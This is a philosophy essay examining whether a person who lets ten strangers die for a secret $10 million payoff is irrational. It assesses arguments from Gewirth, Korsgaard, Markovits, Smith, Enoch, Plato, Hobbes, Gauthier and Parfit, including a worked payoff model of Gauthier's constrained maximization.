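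The right in step 5 is a right to help as well as to non-interference. On Gewirth's view, we must help people who can't secure these goods for themselves when we can do so without a comparable loss to ourselves. The taker would lose a chance to be rich, which is far less than the ten will lose if they die, so she violates their rights.

Gewirth claimed that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have rights, but he didn't claim to have proved that anyone has them. The claim about what agents must hold is enough for a critic of the taker, because if the taker must accept that the ten have rights and acts as if they had none, she contradicts herself.

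The weak point is the move from step 2 to step 3. The taker can accept "I must have freedom and well-being" without accepting "Other people should not interfere", because needing something doesn't commit her to any view about what other people should do. A chess player may need her queen to win, and will do all she can to protect it, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to leave it alone. Alasdair MacIntyre, who denied that human rights exist, added that a claim to a right makes sense only where people have established rules for recognising such claims. Without those rules, he wrote, claiming a right would be like presenting a cheque in a society that had no money.

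Gewirth replied that if the taker doesn't claim a right to freedom and well-being, she must hold that it is acceptable for her to be without them, which she can't do while regarding them as indispensable. But "acceptable" could mean either that she is willing to be without them or that it is permissible for others to leave her without them. The taker would fight to keep her life, yet she can still think it permissible for someone else to take it, or deny that there is any fact about what is permissible between two people whose aims conflict.

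The word "should" in step 3 causes a similar problem when Gewirth universalises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the right in step 4 as a prudential claim, made to protect the agent's own interests. If "others should not interfere" means only that interference would be bad for the agent's purposes, then the universal version says that interference is bad for every agent's purposes. The taker already knows this, and it gives her no reason to stop. If it means that other people have a reason to leave her alone, the universal version does give her a reason to stop, but she never had to accept the original claim.

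Gewirth has a good answer to someone who claims the right for herself alone because she is unusually clever. She would need her freedom and her life just as much if she were stupid, so her claim can't rest on her cleverness. The taker avoids this objection too, because she doesn't claim the right.

### From valuing anything to valuing humanity

Korsgaard accepts the objection that defeats Nagel's and Gewirth's arguments. She writes that consistency can force me to admit that your desires are reasons for you just as mine are reasons for me, but it can't force me to share your reasons. She therefore adds a premise about what reasons are.

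Korsgaard's argument begins with self-consciousness. We can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, and she thinks we can answer only if we have a practical identity, "a description under which you value yourself". Someone might value herself as a mother, a doctor or a citizen, or as the steward of her own interests, which would make her an egoist. Our identities give us reasons, and they also give us obligations, because some acts would destroy our sense of who we are. People express this when they say, "I couldn't live with myself if I did that."

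Here is the argument as it applies to the taker:

1. She can reflect on her desire for the money, so she can act on it only if she treats it as a reason.
2. She can treat it as a reason only in the light of some practical identity.
3. She needs a practical identity because she is human, meaning a reflective animal that can't act without one.
4. So her identity can give her reasons only if it matters what such animals do, and she must value her own humanity for its own sake.
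5. Reasons are public. If her humanity is a source of reasons for her and for others, then the humanity of others is a source of reasons for her.
6. So the humanity of the ten gives her a reason to save them.

In a commentary published with the lectures, G. A. Cohen objected to the early steps. He imagined a Mafioso who sees no point in being good to strangers but lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires him to do something hideous, he may be tempted to back out, but may also feel, as strongly as any decent person ever does, that he couldn't live with himself if he did. By steps 1 and 2, he seems to have an obligation to do it. Cohen argued that Korsgaard had explained what it is like to be under an obligation, but not why our obligations should be moral ones.

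Korsgaard conceded that the Mafioso has a real obligation of a kind, but she held that he hasn't finished thinking. If he kept asking why his code matters until no question remained, he would reach step 4 and see that it matters only because he is a human being who needs something to live by. He would then find that he had to give up the code. *Deep Reflection*, a later defence of Korsgaard, also traces the Mafioso's wrongdoing to inadequate reflection.

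This reply depends on step 4, which is open to doubt. I don't have to value a feature for its own sake just because I couldn't value anything without it. I couldn't value anything without oxygen either, but I value oxygen only because it keeps me alive. The Mafioso could reflect as thoroughly as Korsgaard asks and still conclude that honour is what matters, and that being human is only a means to it. The taker could conclude the same about her own pleasure.

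Even if she does have to value her own humanity, the argument still depends on step 5, for which Korsgaard borrows an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. He considered someone who writes down "S" whenever she has a sensation that nobody else could know about. She can't use "S" wrongly, since it applies to whatever makes her feel like writing "S". But a word that nobody can misuse doesn't mean anything, so no language can be private in principle. Korsgaard thinks reasons are like meanings. Calling something a reason implies that one ought to act on it, so it must be possible to get it wrong. This takes two parties, one who makes a law and one who may disobey it. When I decide what to do, I am both parties, but if I can bind myself, other people must be able to bind me too.

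She supports this with everyday examples. Hearing words in your own language as mere noise is nearly impossible. If I call your name, you stop, and if you walk on, you have to make a small effort to ignore me. When a student asks to talk and you suggest three o'clock tomorrow instead, we would naturally say that the two of you have decided something together. If reasons were private, each of you would have to consult your own reasons separately, announce the result, and hope that the two results matched.

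These examples show that we are very responsive to one another. But Wittgenstein's argument rules out only a language that nobody else could understand, and Korsgaard herself says it leaves room for a personal language. By the same standard, reasons need only be intelligible to other people. A good poker player understands her opponent's reasons and uses that understanding to take his money. Similarly, the taker understands why the ten want to live, and could explain it to anyone who asked, without treating it as a reason for her. She also never meets them, so none of them can call her name, as in the example.

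Korsgaard acknowledges a further gap in a footnote. The deeper identity doesn't always override the shallower ones, and she offers no account of how to settle conflicts between them. So even if all six steps are sound, they show only that the taker has some reason to save the ten. The taker could admit this and say that the money gives her a better reason to let them die.

In *Morality as consistency in living*, Allan Gibbard (1999) tests Korsgaard's whole approach with a more extreme character. He imagines an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the cruel Roman emperor, who aims to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula's beliefs are true, his plans are consistent, and he has thought everything through. If he is possible, then an agent can be both perfectly coherent and monstrous, and no amount of reflection would necessarily improve him.

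Caligula is also a problem for Nagel. We can imagine a version of him who wants everyone to suffer, himself included, and thinks everyone has a reason to bring this about, so his reasons are agent-neutral. He sees himself as one person among many and would count his own torture as a success. He has fully adopted the impersonal standpoint but still has the wrong values. So even if Nagel could show that reasons are agent-neutral, he would also need an argument about which things are good.

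A Kantian can reply that describing a character doesn't make him coherent. We can also describe a largest prime number, and it takes a proof to show that there isn't one. Perhaps Caligula must value his own power to choose, and so must value everyone's. This reply is fair, but the Kantian still needs a proof, which would have to be one of the arguments that the example of Caligula was supposed to test.

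### From flossing to humanity

Markovits, in *Moral Reason* (2014), tries to reach the same conclusion from ordinary means-end reasoning. It is incoherent to value an end and not value the means to it. She thinks it is also incoherent to value a means and not value the deeper end that it serves. In her example, as Worsnip reconstructs it, we can start from something as dull as dental floss:

1. It is incoherent to value regular flossing but not healthy teeth.
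2. It is incoherent to value healthy teeth but not the avoidance of pain, or a longer life.
3. It is incoherent to value these but not value oneself.
4. It is incoherent to value oneself but not value humanity.

Everyone who acts has some end, and the same sort of chain is supposed to run from any end to humanity. Anyone who doesn't value humanity would therefore be incoherent at some step. The taker's chain might run from the $10 million to a house by the sea, then to her own enjoyment, to herself, and finally to humanity.

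To show that the taker is irrational, Markovits also needs to show that letting the ten die goes against valuing humanity as an end. In the Kantian sense, valuing humanity means respecting people and never treating them merely as means. The taker lets the ten die because saving them would mean giving up the money, but she doesn't use them for anything, so a Kantian has to add that respecting people includes rescuing them. Worsnip grants Markovits the claim that all immoral acts go against valuing humanity, because disputes about that claim belong to moral theory, and attacks the chain instead.

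He objects that a combination of attitudes can be coherent and still have something wrong with it. Suppose you plan to propose to your partner tonight and also plan to watch a gory horror film together. Either plan would be fine alone, but combining them is a terrible idea. If you sincerely think it would be a wonderful evening, you have bad judgement, but your plans don't conflict with each other or with anything you believe.

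Worsnip therefore proposes that whether a set of attitudes is incoherent must not depend on whether there are good reasons for them, or on what would count as a good reason for them. Clear cases of incoherence meet this constraint. If someone believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that sales taxes are legitimate, we can see the conflict without having any opinion about taxes. The flossing case doesn't meet it, because valuing flossing but not healthy teeth looks odd only if we can't think of any other good reason to floss. Someone who values flossing for its own sake has peculiar values, but her attitudes are coherent. Markovits comes close to admitting this, saying that the requirement holds only "in the absence of other reasons for regularly flossing".

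We could instead read "the deeper end" as whatever the person herself values the means for. Then it would be incoherent to value flossing as a means to healthy teeth and not value healthy teeth. But on this reading, the chain of ends stops wherever the person's own reasons stop. The taker wants the money for the house and the house for her own enjoyment, and she can stop there without incoherence.

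Step 4 matters most for the taker, because the earlier steps concern only her. One might challenge her to say what makes her worth valuing, if not something the ten also have. She could answer that she doesn't value herself *for* anything. Parents often value their own child this way, without thinking that the child is better than others or that they must care equally about every child with the same qualities. We may think this a poor justification when ten lives are at stake, but that is a judgment about what counts as a good reason, which Worsnip's constraint excludes.

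Markovits could reject the constraint as too narrow, since "structural rationality" is a technical term that she may define more broadly. Worsnip replies that her own project commits her to the constraint. She hopes to settle disputes about what reasons we have by appealing to standards of coherence that both sides already accept, which she calls "a kind of Archimedean point". The standards can't settle these disputes if we must first know which reasons are good in order to know what is coherent.

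A better objection to Worsnip's test might come from Broome's argument that transitivity has no content until we decide which differences between outcomes it is rational to care about. If he is right, transitivity fails the test, as flossing does, even though transitivity is as clear a requirement of coherence as we have. Worsnip could answer, as Dreier and Mamou do, that the person's own concerns settle which differences count. But even if the objection succeeded, it wouldn't follow that the taker is incoherent. The taker doesn't think humanity is what makes her worth valuing, and Markovits would still have to persuade her that it is.

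### Norms from what it is to be an agent

Korsgaard's claim that nobody can act without valuing her own humanity is an example of *constitutivism*, the attempt to derive norms from what it is to be an agent. Constitutivists think that agents, like houses, are subject to standards because of the kind of thing they are. A house is meant to keep out the weather, so one with a leaking roof is a bad house, regardless of anyone's preferences. If the standards for agents include concern for other people, someone who takes the payoff fails to meet a standard that applies to her whatever she wants.

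Michael Smith came to constitutivism after his earlier argument failed. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he held that a state of affairs is desirable only if everyone would want it once their desires had survived all reasoned criticism. By this he meant that they would be fully informed and that their desires would be as general, coherent and unified as possible. He predicted that people in this position would all end up wanting the same things. They would have to do so necessarily, and not by luck. If everyone alive happened to want nothing but pleasure, this would still be an accident, and people elsewhere might have wanted something else. (Psychopaths are an obvious difficulty for this sort of view.)

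In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) looks back after thirty years and calls the attempt a failure. He illustrates the problem with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both reason superbly, and each finds what seem to be good grounds for rejecting the other's premises. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, who wants to maximise welfare, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks roughly that we should follow principles nobody could reasonably reject. Smith would like to say that at least one of them started from bad premises. But to say which premises are bad, he would need to know what is desirable, and he was relying on the agreement of ideal reasoners to establish that. He had tried to avoid this circularity by blaming disagreement on groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but now admits that he couldn't define either without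 assuming what is desirable.

His new argument starts from Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that some kinds of thing set their own standard of goodness. A parasite, for instance, lives off a host, and some parasites do this better than others. An agent is something that can find out what the world is like and satisfy its desires in it. An ideal agent has these two capacities to the fullest extent, and has and uses them *robustly*, meaning that she would still have and use them in somewhat different circumstances.

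Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, argues that a Humean account of the ideal agent contradicts itself. The Humean says that an ideal agent can have any basic desires. But suppose a young woman doesn't care whether she will be able to think clearly at sixty. Her later capacities then depend on luck, because nothing in her protects them from what she does now. To be robust, she must want to keep her capacities and not to interfere with her own later use of them. The Humean account therefore implies both that an ideal agent can have any basic desires and that she must have these two.

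Smith then extends the argument to other people. They can deceive us, frustrate us or kill us, and as children we depend on them to develop any capacities. If they just happen to be well disposed, our agency is fragile. An ideal agent must therefore live among other ideal agents, who all want everyone to have an agent's capacities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. Smith concludes that each of us has a reason to help, a reason not to interfere, and otherwise a reason to do whatever we want. He applies this protection to infants and many animals, since they are agents too.

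The taker ignores the first of these reasons, because dead people have no capacities to exercise. If she got the money by pressing a button that killed the ten, she would also be ignoring the second. Because she lacks desires that an ideal agent would have, she is open to what Smith calls reasoned criticism. He notes in the 2024 paper that such criticism covers more than what people ordinarily call irrationality, so his charge is closer to calling her a defective agent than to accusing her of a mistake in reasoning.

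Most of the doubt concerns the step from herself to others. The taker's agency is more secure if other people want to help her and leave her alone, while her wanting to help them makes their agency more secure. If only the robustness of her own capacities counts, she might do best as the one callous person in a world of kind ones. Smith rules this out by requiring an ideal agent's companions to be ideal too, and they can't be fully secure with a callous person around. He might add that she depends on them, so weakening them weakens her. This has some force in a small group whose members all need one another, but in a world of billions, the deaths of ten strangers make almost no difference to how secure she is.

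Smith also says that the content and weight of the three reasons are vague, and that we will have to make them more precise partly by further philosophy and partly by agreeing on social rules. Most of us will feel sure that ten lives outweigh one person's wish to be rich, but this confidence doesn't come from the definition of an agent.

### Agents and shmagents

In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch objects to constitutivism in general. Suppose a constitutivist proves that nobody counts as an agent unless she has a certain aim. Enoch imagines someone who replies that she doesn't care whether she counts as an agent and is happy to be a *shmagent*, something very like an agent but without that aim. He argues that the proof gives her no reason to adopt the aim unless she has a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent.

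The usual reply is that she has no such choice, because we can't give up agency while we are awake and deciding things. Luca Ferrero developed this reply in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009). Someone who asks whether she has reason to be an agent is weighing considerations in order to decide what to do, which is already an exercise of agency. She can't stop exercising agency to ask her question, whereas a chess player can stop playing to ask whether the game is worth finishing.

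Enoch had anticipated this kind of answer, and defended his objection again in *Shmagency Revisited* (2011). He argues that being unable to stop doing something doesn't give you a reason to do it well. If someone forced you to play chess for the rest of your life, checkmate would still be the aim of the game, but you could still wonder, while playing, whether you had any reason to pursue it.

Matthew Silverstein argued in *The Shmagency Question* (2015) that people have overestimated the objection because they conflate different versions of it. In one version, the objector demands a reason to be an agent at all. A constitutivist who explains reasons for action in terms of agency can reply that this demand makes no sense, because it calls for a reason that exists before there are any reasons. Smith could reply in the same way. He defines our reasons by what our ideal counterparts would want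 us to do, so asking why we should care what they want amounts to asking what reason we have to do what we have reason to do. The taker would then reject the definition. Smith prefers his theory of reasons to the Humean one because it makes ideal agents more robust, and she can ask why that should make it more likely to be true. A tapeworm that kills its host too early is a poor parasite by the standard that comes with being a parasite, but we wouldn't ordinarily infer that it has a reason to do better.

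The taker doesn't want to give up agency in the everyday sense. She compares offers, makes plans and carries them out. She can't escape whatever these activities require, such as taking the means she believes necessary to her ends, but she already meets those requirements. If a constitutivist builds concern for strangers into the definition of an agent, then she has always been a shmagent, someone who acts much as agents do but doesn't fit the definition, and she succeeds by her own standards.

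## Arguments that wrongdoing defeats one's own interests

Even if the taker's attitudes are coherent, the payoff could still be bad for her. A critic could then call her foolish in a sense she already accepts, as we might call a man foolish for selling his house to buy lottery tickets. In the payoff case, nobody will find out and she won't feel guilty, so neither exposure nor guilt can make the payoff bad for her. But Plato, Thomas Hobbes and the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier each thought that wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer in ways that are harder to avoid. Plato thought it damages her soul, while Hobbes and Gauthier focused on what other people do when they can't trust her.

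### Plato on the disordered soul

Glaucon told the story of Gyges to find out whether justice is worth having when nobody is watching. In Book IV of the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates answer by describing what justice is inside a person. Socrates argues that the soul has parts, because the same thing can't act in opposite ways in the same part, at the same time and towards the same object. When a thirsty man refuses to drink, appetite draws him towards the water and reason holds him back. Spirit, which gets angry, is a third part. Socrates gives the example of Leontius, who noticed some corpses at the place of execution. He wanted to look and was disgusted at himself for wanting to, and when he gave in he ran up to the bodies and cursed his own eyes. Leontius was angry with his appetite, so his anger must have come from another part of him.

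Socrates argues that a soul is just when each part does its own work: reason rules and looks after the whole soul, spirit supports reason, and appetite obeys. Injustice is a sort of civil war, in which a part that ought to obey tries to take over. He compares justice to health and injustice to disease, and Glaucon then decides that his original question was ridiculous. Nobody thinks life is worth living with a ruined body, however much food, drink and money he has, so nobody has reason to want to live with a ruined soul. Injustice ruins the soul even if no one sees it, just as a disease harms the body even if it is hidden.

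Secrecy therefore doesn't help the taker against Plato's argument. Plato's difficulty is showing that letting ten people die involves a disordered soul. Socrates says a man with a well-ordered soul would never steal a deposit of gold, betray his friends or break an oath. If that's true, anyone who does such things has a disordered soul. But Socrates' only support for his claim is that each part of a well-ordered soul does its own work, and Glaucon agrees at once. David Sachs objected in 1963 that Plato asserts this connection but never proves it.

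The taker looks like a counterexample because, unlike Leontius, she isn't in conflict with herself. She has worked out what she wants and how to get it, and no craving overrules her judgement. A Platonist can reply that reason isn't ruling her soul if it only calculates how to get money. For Plato, ruling includes knowing what is good for each part of the soul and for the whole, and the taker's goal comes from appetite. This account of ruling is probably closer to what Plato meant, since he describes appetite as by nature insatiable for gain. But the reply relies on the claim that money is a bad thing to want most, which the taker doesn't accept.

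It's also unclear how much one choice can harm the person who makes it. Socrates says that just actions produce justice in the soul as healthy things produce health in the body. This comparison fits habits better than single acts. One greasy meal doesn't cause heart disease, and the taker chooses only once. Perhaps her choice shows that her soul was already diseased. Even then, turning down the money wouldn't cure her, so she might still prefer to take it.

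### Hobbes's answer to the Foole

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes discusses a character he calls the Foole, who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole accepts that people make agreements, or covenants, and that we call it unjust to break them. He asks whether breaking them might sometimes be reasonable for someone looking after his own good, especially if the prize would put him beyond other people's power. One of his examples draws on the English jurist Edward Coke, who had written that if the heir to the crown stands condemned for treason, the crown still passes to him and the condemnation is void from that instant. A prince who murdered his father the king would therefore inherit the throne and no longer stand condemned.

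Hobbes replies that we should judge an act by what the person could foresee. If a man does something that will probably destroy him and an accident saves him, he has still acted unreasonably. Breaking a covenant is such an act, because where no government protects people, everyone is everyone else's enemy and nobody can survive without allies. A man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. An alliance would admit him only by mistake, and he can't reasonably count on such mistakes. A rebel who seizes the crown also teaches others to do the same to him.

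Hobbes's Foole sometimes says what he thinks aloud, but a cleverer one would break his covenants secretly and declare nothing. To answer him, Hobbes must claim that it is never reasonable to bet on other people's ignorance. This is a good rule when discovery means death and the gain is small, but it is less convincing when the gain is enormous and the risk is tiny, and the payoff case involves no risk at all.

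The taker hasn't broken a covenant either. Hobbes defines injustice as not performing one's covenants, and she made none with the ten. His fifth "law of nature", which tells people to accommodate themselves to one another, fits her better. He compares a man who insists on keeping things that are superfluous to him and necessary to others to a stone so irregular that builders throw it away. Someone who lets ten people die so that she can have $10 million of luxuries seems to fit that description. But Hobbes objects to this man because he brings on a war, since the others will fight for what they need. Taking the money wouldn't start a war, because the ten strangers will be dead and nobody else will know that there is anything to fight about.

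### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

Hobbes tried to show that breaking an agreement is always a bad bet, while Gauthier conceded that it is sometimes a good one but argued that keeping the agreement is rational even then. A story in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) helps explain why someone might think so. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He promises the only other driver a large reward for taking him home, where he keeps his money. But he can't lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying the reward would only cost him money, so he wouldn't pay. The other driver can see this and leaves him there for the night. He would have been better off if he were someone who keeps his promises even when doing so is worse for him.

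Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by Agreement*, wanted to show that people who care only about their own interests have reason to accept moral limits on how they pursue them. His argument concerns situations structured like a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and "you" get the following payoffs, where 1 > u'' > u' > 0.

| | The other person cooperates | The other person defects |
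|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | u'' | 0 |
| You defect | 1 | u' |

You do better by defecting, whatever the other person does. The same is true for the other person, so if you both follow this reasoning, you each end up worse off than if you had both cooperated.

Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever has the best expected result for her, so she defects. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, if she expects to do better this way than if nobody cooperated. She defects against everyone else to avoid being exploited.

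Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, sets out a version of the argument in which everyone can see everyone else's character. Constrained maximizers get the higher payoff, u'', when they meet one another and the lower payoff, u', otherwise. Straightforward maximizers always get u' because nobody trusts them. Constrained maximizers therefore do better as long as there is any chance of meeting another one.

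The obvious objection is that seeming trustworthy and cheating would be better still. Gauthier answered that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their characters better than by guessing but not perfectly. How much constraint benefits someone then depends on how often people judge correctly. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained one fools and exploits her. In all other meetings, both people defect.

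A constrained maximizer can count on u' as a baseline. With probability rp she meets a fellow cooperator and they recognise each other, which gains her u'' − u'. With probability (1 − r)q someone exploits her, and she loses u'. Her expected payoff is therefore:

u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'

A straightforward maximizer has the same baseline. With probability rq she exploits somebody, which gains her 1 − u'. Her expected payoff is:

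u' + rq(1 − u')

Constraint pays when the constrained maximizer's total is larger. If we cancel u' from both sides and divide by rq(u'' − u'), the condition becomes:

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u'))

The fraction before the plus sign compares what an exploiter gains with what two cooperators each gain. The fraction after it covers the constrained maximizer's losses to exploiters and shrinks as constrained maximizers become more common.

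Suppose that u' is 1/3, u'' is 2/3, and half the population is constrained. The fractions are then 2 and 1, so p/q must exceed 3 for constraint to pay. If cooperators recognise each other 80% of the time and exploiters succeed 20% of the time, the ratio is 4, and constraint pays, with an expected payoff of about 0.43 against 0.40. If the figures are 60% and 30%, the ratio is only 2, and straightforward maximizers do better, with about 0.43 against 0.38. The threshold depends heavily on how much of the population is constrained. If only a tenth is, p/q must exceed 11, while if nine-tenths are, a ratio a little over 2 is enough.

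So whether a given person should want to be constrained is an empirical question, and the answer will vary from place to place. The model is also simple. Mintoff points out that two constrained maximizers could get stuck, each waiting for a sign that the other will cooperate. We can't fix this by defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with constrained maximizers, because that definition is circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested that they could look for some other trait in each other, such as a willingness to cooperate once the other person has done so. Mintoff also objects to treating r as fixed, since other people are also choosing what to be like.

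### Why a constrained maximizer would take the money

Even if Gauthier is right about all of this, his formula makes sense only if u'' is larger than u', so that there is something to gain from cooperating. If the taker leaves the money, the ten will live, but they won't do anything for her. As u'' gets closer to u', the ratio that constraint requires grows without limit, and when there is no gain at all, constraint can't benefit her, however well she judges people. A constrained maximizer would take the money too, because she restrains herself only where she expects to benefit from a practice of restraint.

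This fits Gauthier's earlier argument, in his 1983 lecture *The Incompleat Egoist*, that egoism succeeds in parametric choices and fails in strategic ones. In his example, Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian won't be there. If Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, Jane just has to estimate how likely that is. Her choice is parametric, because her circumstances don't respond to her. If Brian wants to go only if Jane will be there, each has to guess what the other is guessing, and the choice is strategic. The ten strangers aren't adjusting their behaviour to the taker's, so hers is a parametric choice.

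The taker has no reason to make a deal with the ten because they have nothing to offer her. If they could raise $11 million between them and pay her to save them, everybody would be better off with a deal. By Gauthier's argument, she would then have a reason to keep her side of it after they had paid, even if she could also secretly collect the other $10 million.

A defender of Gauthier might suggest that the ten could have offered the taker something earlier. Suppose eleven people know that one of them will get the chance to take $10 million at the cost of the other ten lives, but don't know which one. Most would gladly agree that whoever gets the chance must refuse, since each is ten times as likely to be a potential victim as to receive the offer. A constrained maximizer who had made this agreement would keep it. But the taker never made one, and Gauthier wouldn't let us pretend that she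 had. John Rawls derived principles of justice by asking what people would choose if they didn't know who they were. In the 1983 lecture, Gauthier contrasts this with his own approach, in which bargainers know their circumstances and abilities. A bargainer who knows she already has the offer has no reason to agree to refuse it.

Learning what sort of person she is would give her business partners cause for alarm only if someone who lets strangers die is also likely to cheat her partners. Not all callous people are like that, or criminal gangs would not last long. As MacIntosh notes in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier recommends a disposition to behave morally towards people who have the same disposition. The taker can be scrupulously fair to everyone who is in a position to be fair to her.

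Another of Gauthier's principles, which he adapts from John Locke and calls the proviso, forbids people to improve their own position by making others worse off. Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, explains that it prohibits worsening someone's situation but not failing to better it. You worsen someone's situation if they end up worse off than they would have been in your absence. The ten would have died in the taker's absence, so she doesn't violate the proviso by letting them die. She does violate it in the harsher variant, where she presses a button that kills them. But Gauthier defends the proviso mainly on the ground that people won't willingly keep agreements with someone who has preyed on them, and the people she kills can't make or keep agreements.

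### Rational irrationality

A further problem arises even where both sides have something to gain. The stranded driver would have been better off as a trustworthy person, so it would have been rational for him to become one if he could. But it may not follow that it would be rational for him to pay the reward when he got home, since he would already have his lift.

Parfit argues that an act can be irrational even if it was rational to make oneself disposed to do it. He adapts an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he refuses. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may well kill the whole family anyway so that they can't identify him. The man takes a drug that causes temporary madness, in front of the robber. He reels about the room, saying that he loves his children and asking the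 robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only run away. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality", because it was rational to take the drug but what the man does under its influence is irrational.

Gauthier replied that the crazy behaviour is rational because it convinces the robber. Parfit therefore changed the example in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). Suppose the robber recognises the drug and knows what it does, so the man doesn't need to act strangely to convince him. The man still beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to keep them. These acts achieve nothing, but they come from a state that is useful to him, and on Gauthier's view that is enough to make them rational.

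Parfit's other main example is set on a desert island, where two people can't hide their characters from each other. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he has made the other his slave. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which makes it pointless to threaten him. Then the man with the bomb forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit reports that Gauthier, writing "We are unmoved," at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die.

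Later, Gauthier held only that it is rational to act on a disposition as long as we have reason to think that acquiring it made our lives go better. The man who is about to die over a coconut no longer has reason to think this about his disposition. But Parfit can add that the disposition saved the man's life some years ago, so that it has been good for him on balance, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. It would still be absurd not to hand over the coconut. If Gauthier retreated again and said that the disposition must be useful at the time of acting, he could no longer explain why we should keep promises that we could break quickly and in secret, because we would do best to stop being trustworthy for long enough to break them.

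One of Gauthier's replies comes from his work on nuclear deterrence. David Lewis had argued that it could be rational to intend to retaliate against an attack, since the intention might prevent one, but irrational to retaliate if the attack came anyway. Gauthier answered that someone who accepts a policy can't consistently reject the actions it requires. If it is worth being a trustworthy person, keeping promises even when it is disadvantageous is part of what one has chosen. Parfit responds that the benefits come from having the disposition, and that the disadvantageous acts are only its unwelcome side effects. The stranded man gets home because the other driver believes he will pay, and the payment itself gets him nothing.

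Parfit has the stronger argument here, at least if rationality means serving one's own interests. If we still feel that the man ought to pay, this is probably because he promised and the driver kept his side of the bargain, and those reasons don't depend on what is good for him.

Gauthier eventually gave up the idea that each rational act must maximize the agent's own expected benefit. According to Hurley's review of Gauthier's collection *Rational Deliberation* (2022), he came to think that rational people who interact should aim at a Pareto-optimal outcome, one that can't be improved for anybody without making it worse for somebody else. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, this makes cooperation itself the rational choice, without any appeal to dispositions. The taker could object that she never agreed to aim at such outcomes. She would also achieve one by taking the money, since taking it is better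 for her and leaving it is better for the ten, which makes both outcomes Pareto-optimal.

### Wrongs that do tend to backfire

Real wrongdoers don't have the taker's guarantees. A builder who pockets deposits and disappears, or a partner who skims money from the firm, will usually need other people's trust again. They also tend to be overconfident about not getting caught, so Hobbes's warning against relying on other people's mistakes is good advice for them. Gauthier's condition is easier to meet in small communities and long partnerships, where people know one another well and most of them are honest, than among strangers who trade once. Plato's account fits someone like a gambler who steals from his family to pay his debts and hates himself for it, because his appetites have taken over and he would admit it.

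In the cases that concern trust, though, these people are foolish only because the odds are against them. If a fraudster really is safe, neither Hobbes's argument nor Gauthier's gives us a convincing reason to call him irrational, although his victims lose just as much. On both arguments, our reason to protect people also depends on what they can do in return, so we have little reason to protect infants, animals, prisoners, the very poor in distant countries or people who haven't been born yet. The taker would have an excellent selfish reason to save the ten strangers if they were billionaires who would hear what she had given up for them, but none if they were beggars.

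## Whether an aim can be irrational in itself

The arguments so far depend on finding a conflict within the taker, either among her attitudes or between her choice and her own interests. A critic could instead say that preferring $10 million to ten lives is irrational in itself, however well it fits with the taker's other beliefs and desires. Hume denied that any preference could be irrational in this way. Parfit disagreed, and used strange imaginary characters to show why.

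### Coherent people who still seem irrational

In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip (2021) describe two deluded brothers, Tom and Tim. Each believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. Tim concludes that he can fly, but Tom has tried several times and believes that he can't. Tim is more structurally rational, because his beliefs are consistent and Tom's aren't. But he is less substantively rational, because he holds two beliefs against his evidence and Tom holds only one. We need both kinds of rationality to make both comparisons.

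The same goes for what people do. Another of their characters, Talia, intends to count the blades of grass in her garden. This gives her no great pleasure, serves no purpose and keeps her from better things. If she didn't bother to keep a tally, she would be failing to take the means to her end. But even if she keeps a careful tally and her plans fit together perfectly, it's still natural to call her irrational, because she has no good reason to count grass.

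Unlike the salmonella victim, the taker can't plead ignorance, because she knows that the ten will die. If their deaths are a reason for her to refuse the money, she knows enough to recognize it.

A Humean might say that Talia has an odd hobby but is not irrational. That is harder to say of the characters in Parfit's examples, because they choose agony.

### Future Tuesdays and the one-mile line

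In *The Best Objection To The Self-Interest Theory*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit allows that many peculiar desires are perfectly rational. He loved cold showers and knew that other people hate them. Many people can't bear the sound of squeaking chalk but don't mind very similar squeaks. Nagel imagined someone who wants parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some into a rocket. Parfit calls this "an excellent whim". On his view, a desire is irrational if its object is in no respect worth wanting, and more irrational still if its object is worth avoiding. He thinks the best examples of irrational desires are people's attitudes to future pains and pleasures.

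Parfit's most famous character has *Future-Tuesday Indifference*. This man cares about the quality of his future experiences in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He chooses an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt far more, that he will be the one it hurts, and that Tuesday is only a division of the calendar. When Tuesday comes, he will mind the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit says that the man prefers the worse of two pains for no reason, and that this is irrational.

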